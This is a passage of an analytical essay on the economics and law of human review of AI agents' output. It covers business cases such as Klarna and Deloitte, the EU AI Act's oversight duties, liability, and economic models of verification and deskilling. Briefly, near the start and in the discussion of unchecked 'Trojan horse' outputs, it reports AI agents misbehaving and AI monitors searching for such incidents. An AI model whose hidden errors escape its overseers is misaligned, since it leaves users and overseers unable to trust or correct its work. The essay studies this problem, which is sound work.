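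Finding these incidents afterwards is expensive too. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and says it is spending more than $500,000 a day on having AI models search its records for misbehaviour. At $50 each, $500,000 would buy 10,000 human reviews a day. OpenAI's earlier search covered billions of runs, and at 10,000 a day people would take about 270 years to review one billion.

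The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of security incidents involving AI, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A reporting duty would make it riskier for a company not to know what its agents had done, though it wouldn't require anyone to read the agents' work before release.

### Why three companies changed course

Companies sometimes bring people back after automating a job. The causes differed in three well-known cases, so bringing people back doesn't by itself prove that a company removed human review too soon.

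In September 2026, Meta launched a feature that let Muse, its personal AI agent, phone businesses to book haircuts or ask for quotes. The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse* carries a Reuters report, based on internal company posts, that human contractors were quietly making some of the calls, partly because businesses wouldn't always talk to a machine. In *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, Shivam describes a Meta employee's complaint that an insurance company kept hanging up on the AI.

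In some tests, human callers could raise the success rate to between 95 and 98 percent. AI calls did worse, but the report doesn't give the difference. Employees worried about contractors hearing private information, and one employee found that a contractor had made a racist reference during a call. A Meta vice-president said that testing the calls without proper disclosure was "a miss" and that the company had temporarily withdrawn the feature.

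The contractors were doing the agent's job rather than checking it, so missing review was not the cause here. Google's earlier calling system, Duplex, had the same difficulty. In 2019 a person started about a quarter of Duplex calls and had to step in on 15 percent of the rest, so the AI completed only about 64 percent alone. These figures show that an "autonomous" service may employ many people out of sight, but they don't show that its finished work needs a reviewer.

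Klarna, a Swedish payments company and bank, had paused hiring for more than a year while it developed AI. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). The company began testing a remote workforce for customer service. In PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski says customers should always be able to reach a person.

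A Klarna spokesperson told Fortune that the company was still "AI-first" and that, apart from the freelance service agents, it would not replace employees who left. Klarna (2026) reported that its headcount at the end of 2025 was 49 percent lower than in 2022. That figure may not count freelance and outsourced agents, so it probably doesn't measure how many people were answering customers.

Klarna hasn't published an error rate for its AI service, so we can't tell whether wrong answers were a large part of the problem. Customers may have found the chatbot frustrating even when its answers were right. If so, having someone approve every reply wouldn't have helped much, and it would have made customers wait. The company instead offered them a person to talk to.

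Poor review was much more clearly to blame at Deloitte Australia. In October 2025 the consulting firm agreed to repay the final instalment of a A$440,000 contract with the federal employment department. Deloitte's report on the welfare compliance system cited works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found the problems after the department published the report. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model.

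Deloitte did not publicly confirm that AI had produced the false references, but somebody should have noticed them either way. In a report with 140 references, checking each one for five minutes would take less than 12 hours. At A$300 an hour, that would cost about A$3,500, or 0.8 percent of the contract. The department also missed the errors, but said the corrections did not affect the report's recommendations.

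### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act goes further than most laws in requiring human oversight. Under Article 14, providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override or ignore an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

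These duties are not yet in force. For uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education, they were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Even then, Article 14 generally won't require a person to read each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Most of the work in earlier sections, including ordinary software, marketing copy and contracts drafted by private law firms, isn't high-risk under the Act. Green's criticism of older oversight policies also applies to this law, because an organisation can give a reviewer training and authority without showing that they catch errors.

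Article 50 of the Act also gives publishers a reason to keep an editor. It requires a label on AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Since readers tend to trust labelled articles less, the exemption could be worth more to a newspaper than the editor's corrections. It could also lead a newspaper to count a quick glance as a review.

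Laws on dismissal are narrower but more demanding. In September 2026 California banned employers from relying on AI alone to fire people. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar restriction in October 2025. A ban on AI-only decisions still lets AI recommend whom to fire, so its effect will depend on how much a manager has to do before agreeing.

European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they seriously affect a person. Uber cut off several drivers after software flagged them for fraud, and said its staff had reviewed the decisions. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this review was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. If other courts follow this approach, a firm will need evidence of what its reviewers did, and a record showing only that they approved each decision won't be enough.

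### Whether the reviewer is there to take the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, raises a serious objection to rules like these in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, even if they had little real control over it. This protects the system and the company behind it.

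In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. She was alone in the car, though Uber had previously put two people in each one. American crash investigators faulted her, but they also blamed Uber's poor safety management and its failure to guard against driver inattention. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, which settled with the victim's family. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

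A reviewer can have hundreds of an agent's outputs to approve and no time to read them. The firm may even prefer this. Suppose 2 percent of an agent's outputs contain an error that causes $10,000 of harm, an average of $200 per output. The firm can pay for a careful review or a quick approval.

| | Quick approval | Careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per output | $5 | $50 |
| Share of errors caught | 5% | 60% |
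| Firm's total cost if it pays for every missed error | $195 | $130 |
| Firm's total cost if human approval frees it from paying | $5 | $50 |

A firm that has to pay for every missed error will choose the careful review, but if a signature frees it from liability, it will choose the quick approval and leave outsiders or the reviewer to bear the losses from missed errors. The quick approval becomes cheaper for the firm once a signature spares it more than about 59 percent of those losses.

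Real firms can rarely shift that much onto an employee. In most legal systems an employer must pay for harm its staff negligently cause at work, and few reviewers could afford the damages. Deloitte, not the individual who failed to check the references, gave the refund, and OpenAI apologized as a company. Freelancers and licensed professionals are more exposed personally. The writer of the summer reading list lost his work with King Features, and courts fine individual lawyers for invented citations.

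Those lawyers were not crumple zones in Elish's sense, because they had the time and authority to check and chose not to. The objection is strongest when a firm controls the reviewer's workload and then blames the reviewer for missing something. It is an argument against making people responsible for work they can't realistically check. A firm can answer it by giving reviewers fewer outputs, more time and the power to refuse.

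How much a reviewer's approval protects a firm also depends on the form of liability. Under a negligence rule, an injured person has to show that the firm failed to take reasonable care, and a signed approval may help the firm's defence even if the review was poor. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm however careful it was, so review helps only if it prevents errors. The European Union's new product liability rules, which member states have to adopt by 9 December 2026, extend strict liability for defective products to software. But they cover only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a client who loses money because of a badly drafted contract or a faulty report will usually have to rely on its own contract with the firm or prove negligence.

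## Whether checking stays human work in the long run

Legislators can rewrite liability rules and agents will keep improving, so we can't predict from today's law and error rates who will check work in twenty years. Several economists have built models that bear on the question, and they disagree mostly about whether machines will eventually take over the checking as well as the work.

### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

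The model that deals most directly with checking comes from Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They give every task two costs. The first is

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × knowledge)

Knowledge here includes both public science and a firm's private data. As computing power and knowledge grow, this cost keeps falling. The other is

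cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes for a mistake to become apparent, which can be milliseconds for a programming error and years for a venture capital investment. Catalini and his co-authors count the whole delay as part of checking, not just the hours spent reading, because someone is answerable for the result until the outcome is known. Experienced people can check faster because they can often foresee a failure without waiting for it.

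A firm automates a task if an agent costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to check the result if checking costs less than the most it will pay for safety. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones, shown here with an illustrative example of each.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone (a short program with good tests) | Runaway risk zone (a company's long-term strategy) |
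| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone (mending a leaking pipe) | Pure tacit zone (mentoring a young scientist) |

In the model, agents add to useful output only in the safe industrial zone. Suppose agents can cheaply do 50 of every 100 tasks, and firms can afford to check 40 of those 50. That leaves 10 tasks that agents can do but firms can't afford to check. If agents can later do 80 tasks and firms can still afford to check only the same 40, the difference grows to 40 tasks and verified output doesn't rise. Catalini and colleagues call this difference the measurability gap, and expect it to widen because computing power grows faster than human experience.

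The example assumes that agents could already do every checkable task at the start. If checkable tasks were no easier or harder for agents than other tasks, agents could do 20 of the checkable tasks at first and 32 later, so verified output would rise by 60 percent. The number of unchecked tasks that agents did would still grow from 30 to 48, and verified output could never exceed 40, the total number of checkable tasks.

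Some unchecked work will go against what people wanted. If one task in ten does, going from 10 unchecked tasks to 40 raises the number of bad results from one to four. Catalini and his co-authors compare such results to a Trojan horse because they look sound until the feedback delay has passed.

The formulas also suggest what might help. The longest delay at which a firm can still afford a check is

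budget for checking × experience / wage

If stricter liability doubled the budget, firms could check work whose mistakes take twice as long to appear. Better monitoring tools would help by revealing mistakes sooner.

### How much the answer depends on definitions

Catalini and his co-authors haven't estimated the model's quantities from data. They take the wage, the budget for checking and the growth of computing power as given. The model therefore gives us reasons to expect a gap, but we can't use it to work out whether the gap is four points or 40, or when it will become serious.

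The cost of a check depends heavily on how pay rises with experience. If pay rises in proportion to experience, all experts cost the same per check, but if it rises faster, the most experienced cost more. For example, an expert with four times the experience of a colleague and eight times the pay costs twice as much per check, even though she works faster. If pay does rise faster than experience, the most difficult work may be the first that firms can't afford to check.

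The feedback delay may exaggerate the cost of checking. A missing limit on damages in a supplier's contract may not matter for years, but a lawyer can spot it in minutes. A firm can also insure against the later loss without paying a lawyer for the whole period. The formula is more convincing for company strategy, where reading the plan tells you little about whether it will work.

A larger difficulty is that verification stays human in the model partly by definition. Any check that a machine can measure, such as a software test, counts as machine work, and whatever remains counts as human verification. If people do 40 kinds of check and automated reviewers learn to do 30 of them reliably, those 30 become machine work and the other ten are still called human verification, though most people would say that machines had taken over three-quarters of the checking.

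Catalini and colleagues themselves explain why the human part in checking could keep shrinking. When an expert corrects an agent, the correction becomes training data that helps the next agent work without the expert. They call this the codifier's curse. An expert who refuses to take part gains little, because a competitor can sell much the same knowledge.

They do consider AI systems that check other AI systems, at a cost that falls towards zero as computing power grows. But they assume this is far more dangerous than human checking, because the agent and its checker share errors. The evidence on correlated errors supports assuming some added danger, but doesn't establish how much. If the added danger is small enough, human checking would mostly stop being a bottleneck.

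The model also undervalues unchecked work that turns out to be right. If nine in ten of the 40 unchecked tasks succeed, those 36 successes count as neither useful output nor harm. A firm using the break-even rule would count them as useful, and would release unread product descriptions if mistakes were rare and did little harm. So a shortage of reviewers limits useful output much less in low-risk work than the model implies.

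### When the last human task becomes more valuable

Other economists start with the skills that machines lack. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model tools that help people think. They assume that such tools replace skill in carrying out a task, but may or may not make human judgment more valuable, depending on the kind of tool. One type, which they call opportunity judgment, always becomes more valuable in their model. It is the ability to notice that a process is worth starting or improving.

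That is closer to choosing goals than to checking results. A reviewer mostly needs what they call payoff judgment, which includes recognising good work. Their most definite result therefore supports keeping people in charge of what agents work on, but is less relevant to who should check their work.

The result also depends on people remaining better than agents at noticing opportunities. Catalini and colleagues object that Agrawal and his co-authors treat human flexibility as a fixed advantage, while agents with better data could learn more and more of it. If agents came to notice opportunities as well as people do, judgment would no longer protect anyone's job.

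A different argument starts from how tasks depend on one another. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Since one bad part can ruin the whole product, the model multiplies the quality of the tasks:

output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

With five tasks at a quality of 0.9 each, output is the product, 0.59. Improving the last task to 0.95 adds 0.033. If machines raise the other four to 0.99, the same improvement adds 0.048, so better human work on the last task is worth about 46 percent more than before.

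In *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), workers can also shift their time when a machine takes over one task, spending longer on the others and doing them better. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can take more care over strategy. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, and that forecasts that simply add up the tasks AI can do will overstate job losses.

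This applies only to some reviewers. If a reviewer contributes something the agent lacks, such as knowledge of what the client wants, better agents make that contribution more valuable. But a reviewer who only catches the agent's slips becomes less valuable as agents improve, because there are fewer slips to catch. Reviewers may not get the extra time either. At the software company that tried to double its output, each reviewer got about twice as many pull requests.

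Human review could also last for years and then disappear quickly. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may have to automate several connected tasks at once, even if the technology improves smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also does the neighbouring steps. One plausible reason is that every handover to a person takes time. A human check between an agent's draft and an automated test would then be an obvious one to remove.

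Weak-link models apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. Catalini and colleagues cite work by Jones and Tonetti in which automation leads to explosive growth only if it removes every weak link in production. Catalini and colleagues argue that human verification will be the last weak link. By Amdahl's law, a process that is 99 percent automated can run at most 100 times faster if people still do the remaining 1 percent at their old speed.

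Restrepo reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming that machines eventually do every task essential to growth. As Catalini and his co-authors summarise his 2025 model, people still earn wages, and total wages don't fall below their earlier level, but labour's share of national income approaches zero. People keep only work that growth doesn't depend on. Bottlenecks matter in both arguments, but the two differ over whether checking will always need a person, and neither model can establish that.

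### Supervisors who know more than the machine

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models a firm in which workers take on problems and pass the ones they can't solve to an expert. Each person's knowledge is a number between 0 and 1, equal to the share of problems they can solve alone. An autonomous AI agent can be either the worker or the expert.

Consider an expert who can solve 95 percent of problems and supervises agents that solve 80 percent. Helping with one problem takes her half as long as a whole job would. The number of agents she can support is

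1 / (time per request × share of problems the agents can't solve) = 1 / (0.5 × 0.2) = 10

With her help, the ten agents solve 9.5 problems on average. Renting them at the model's market price costs the equivalent of 8 solved problems, so she can earn 1.5, compared with 0.95 if she worked alone. If the agents improve until they solve 90 percent of problems, she can support 20 of them. They solve 19 problems and cost 18, leaving her with 1. She earns less for supervising twice as many agents because there is less that she knows and they don't.

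The effect on jobs depends on how capable the AI is. If it has only as much knowledge as people who did routine work before it was introduced, it moves people out of routine work and into expert roles. If it has as much knowledge as people who were already experts, it pushes the least knowledgeable of them back into routine work. In either case, nobody with less knowledge than the AI acts as an expert, so people keep the supervisory jobs only as long as some of them have more knowledge than it does.

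But this expert only answers requests for help, which the agents in the model make when they can't solve a problem. Real agents often don't realise that they are wrong, and an expert who waits to be asked won't see those errors. The model is therefore more useful for predicting who handles escalated cases than who reviews finished work.

Ide and Talamàs also assume that there is always more work than people and agents can do, which is why nobody in their main model is unemployed. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, builds on their work to show what happens when computing power outgrows the available work.

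| Computing power | Can AI finish work without a person? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce compared with the available work | Yes | Everyone has work, and people earn money by saving computing time |
| More than enough for the available work | Yes | People who know less than the AI lose their jobs, and owners of the scarce work opportunities gain |
| More than enough for the available work | No | Everyone has work, and all income goes to labour, but wages become more equal |

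The last row shows how much a required human step can matter. If a rule requires a lawyer to sign each filing, AI can't finish the job alone, however good it is at legal work. Garicano gives radiology as an example. Some AI systems were beating radiologists on benchmarks by 2017, but demand for radiologists and their wages have since reached record highs. He attributes this to liability and the variety of real cases, which still require a person.

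In Garicano's model, firms can also create new work for agents. They have to pay to turn a vague need into a clear job, supply the data and verify the result. If this costs 0.3 per job and an agent working alone produces 0.8 on average, new work is profitable. Firms keep creating it until computing power is scarce again and the price of computing power settles at 0.5. If the cost is 0.9, new work loses money and firms stop creating it.

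In this model, cheaper checking protects employment in general because it makes more kinds of work worth doing. It could do so even if machines did the checking. The theory is therefore consistent with a future in which most people have jobs but few of them review AI work.

### Where future reviewers would come from

Even if people remain the best checkers, firms will need enough of them. Experts usually learn their trade by doing simpler work first, and agents are taking over some of that work. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that a firm can keep a senior job intact while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. For example, a law firm might keep the partner who reads a brief but cut the junior lawyer who drafted it.

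*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that this makes AI different from earlier automation. Cash machines and office software replaced particular tasks but left people other ways into the occupation, whereas AI often replaces the work beginners do. Catalini calls the result a "missing junior loop", and Murray quotes him saying "the ladder is breaking".

In the simplest version of his model, a society's stock of experience settles at

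(time spent on routine work + time spent on practice) / rate at which experience is lost

If people spend half their time on routine work, don't practise separately and lose a tenth of their experience each year, their stock of experience settles at 5. If agents reduce routine work to a fifth of people's time, it settles at 2. At the same wage, each check then costs two and a half times as much. Only half of the decline would happen in the first seven years, so firms could cut junior jobs for a long time before they noticed a shortage of experts.

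People could replace the lost experience by practising on simulated cases, which AI could make cheaper and more realistic. Catalini and colleagues see a limit to this, because a machine could also learn any task that people can simulate perfectly. However, their formula leaves out what people learn while reviewing. Programmers say they learn from reading colleagues' code, so a junior who reviews agents' work under supervision might still become an expert.

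Training may also be affordable for society but a bad investment for one employer. If a trainee costs $60,000 a year for three years and then does 2,000 reviews a year for 20 years, the training adds $4.50 to the cost of each review. If the trainee leaves for a competitor after two years of reviewing, it adds $45, so each firm would rather hire reviewers that somebody else has trained.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows that it matters which experts beginners work with, as well as how many junior jobs there are. In its model, beginners acquire the skill of the expert they work beside. Automating entry-level work raises output immediately, but the best experts may then take on fewer beginners.

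For example, suppose an expert with a skill level of 10, one of the best in her field, used to train four beginners. After automation she needs only two, and the other two find jobs with an expert whose level is 6. All four still have work, but when they become the next generation of experts, their average skill is 8 rather than 10. They then pass on less to the people they train.

Beginners would gladly pay to learn from the best expert, but they have little money and can't borrow against skills they don't yet have. They can offer only their labour, which automation has made less useful. Ide also describes how automation could help. An expert who trains four beginners would train six if automation saved her enough time to run three times as many projects, each with half as many beginners. He thinks the early evidence fits the harmful case better, but direct evidence on who trains with whom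 is scarce.

### Junior jobs since the arrival of generative AI

The best-known evidence on junior jobs comes from American payroll records. In 2025 the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other work. Catalini and colleagues note that the losses were concentrated in jobs where AI mostly did the work itself, and that employment was stable or growing where it mainly assisted people. Ide cites four other studies that find weaker employment for junior workers in exposed occupations.

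In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so they don't present this as a general collapse in employment. A relative gap also doesn't measure how many jobs have gone. If employment rose by 10 percent in the comparison group and fell by 11 percent in the exposed group, the gap would be 19 percent.

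AI may not explain the whole gap. Lambert and Schindler offer remote work as an explanation. A firm whose senior staff are rarely in the office may find beginners harder to train, and so hire fewer of them. The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate, because many of the jobs that language models can help with are also jobs that people can do from home. If remote work is the main cause, bringing people back to the office might increase the supply of reviewers more than limiting the use of agents would.

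Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment in September 2026. That counts against the idea that AI has shut graduates out of work, but it is compatible with a large gap in jobs exposed to AI. If a fifth of graduates would normally enter those jobs and 19 percent of that group no longer could, fewer than 4 percent of all graduates would need to look elsewhere. If most of them found other work, unemployment would barely change.

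The supply of future reviewers depends on what other work graduates find. A graduate who becomes a shop manager instead of a programmer isn't unemployed, but won't be reviewing code in ten years. Ide mentions anecdotal reports that some graduates are joining smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them. Employment and unemployment figures don't show whether they learn as much there.

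### Whether people lose skill when AI helps

Beginners who do find jobs may learn less if AI does the difficult parts. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested for this effect in nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher on practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without AI. A tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127 percent and largely avoided the harm to exam scores.

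In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, and averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 percent for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing faults, which is much of what a code reviewer does. The experiment was small, and because it tested people soon after a single task, it can't show how much they would have learned over a year.

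Both experiments measured how well people learned something new. The evidence that people lose skills they already have is weaker. Margondai and colleagues discuss a 2025 study of doctors who look for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found growths in 22.4 percent of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4 percent before.

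The study wasn't a randomised experiment and covered only 19 doctors. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. Other measures that should also have worsened, such as detection of advanced growths, didn't fall significantly.

An experiment on essay writing is also inconclusive. In the first session, 83 percent of the participants who used a language model couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just written. That suggests they paid little attention to the text, but forgetting the words of one essay doesn't mean losing the ability to write. The study had 54 participants, had not been peer reviewed, and has drawn published criticism of its analysis.

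Older technologies are a reason for doubt. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite an analysis of more than 400,000 older adults that linked technology use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment, although healthier people may simply use more technology. Generative AI could have a different effect because it composes and reasons as well as doing arithmetic, but that is still mostly a hypothesis.

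Aviation may be the closest comparison to reviewing agents' work. Pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual skills but get worse at tracking the situation, working out what has failed and deciding what to do next. Reviewers need those skills too. None of these studies measured how many of an agent's errors people catch after several years of not doing the work themselves, which is what a firm would need to know.

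Pilots practise rare failures in simulators, and reviewers could do something similar by working without AI one day a month, or about 5 percent of their working time. A firm that depends on their judgment would have to count that time as part of the cost of checking.
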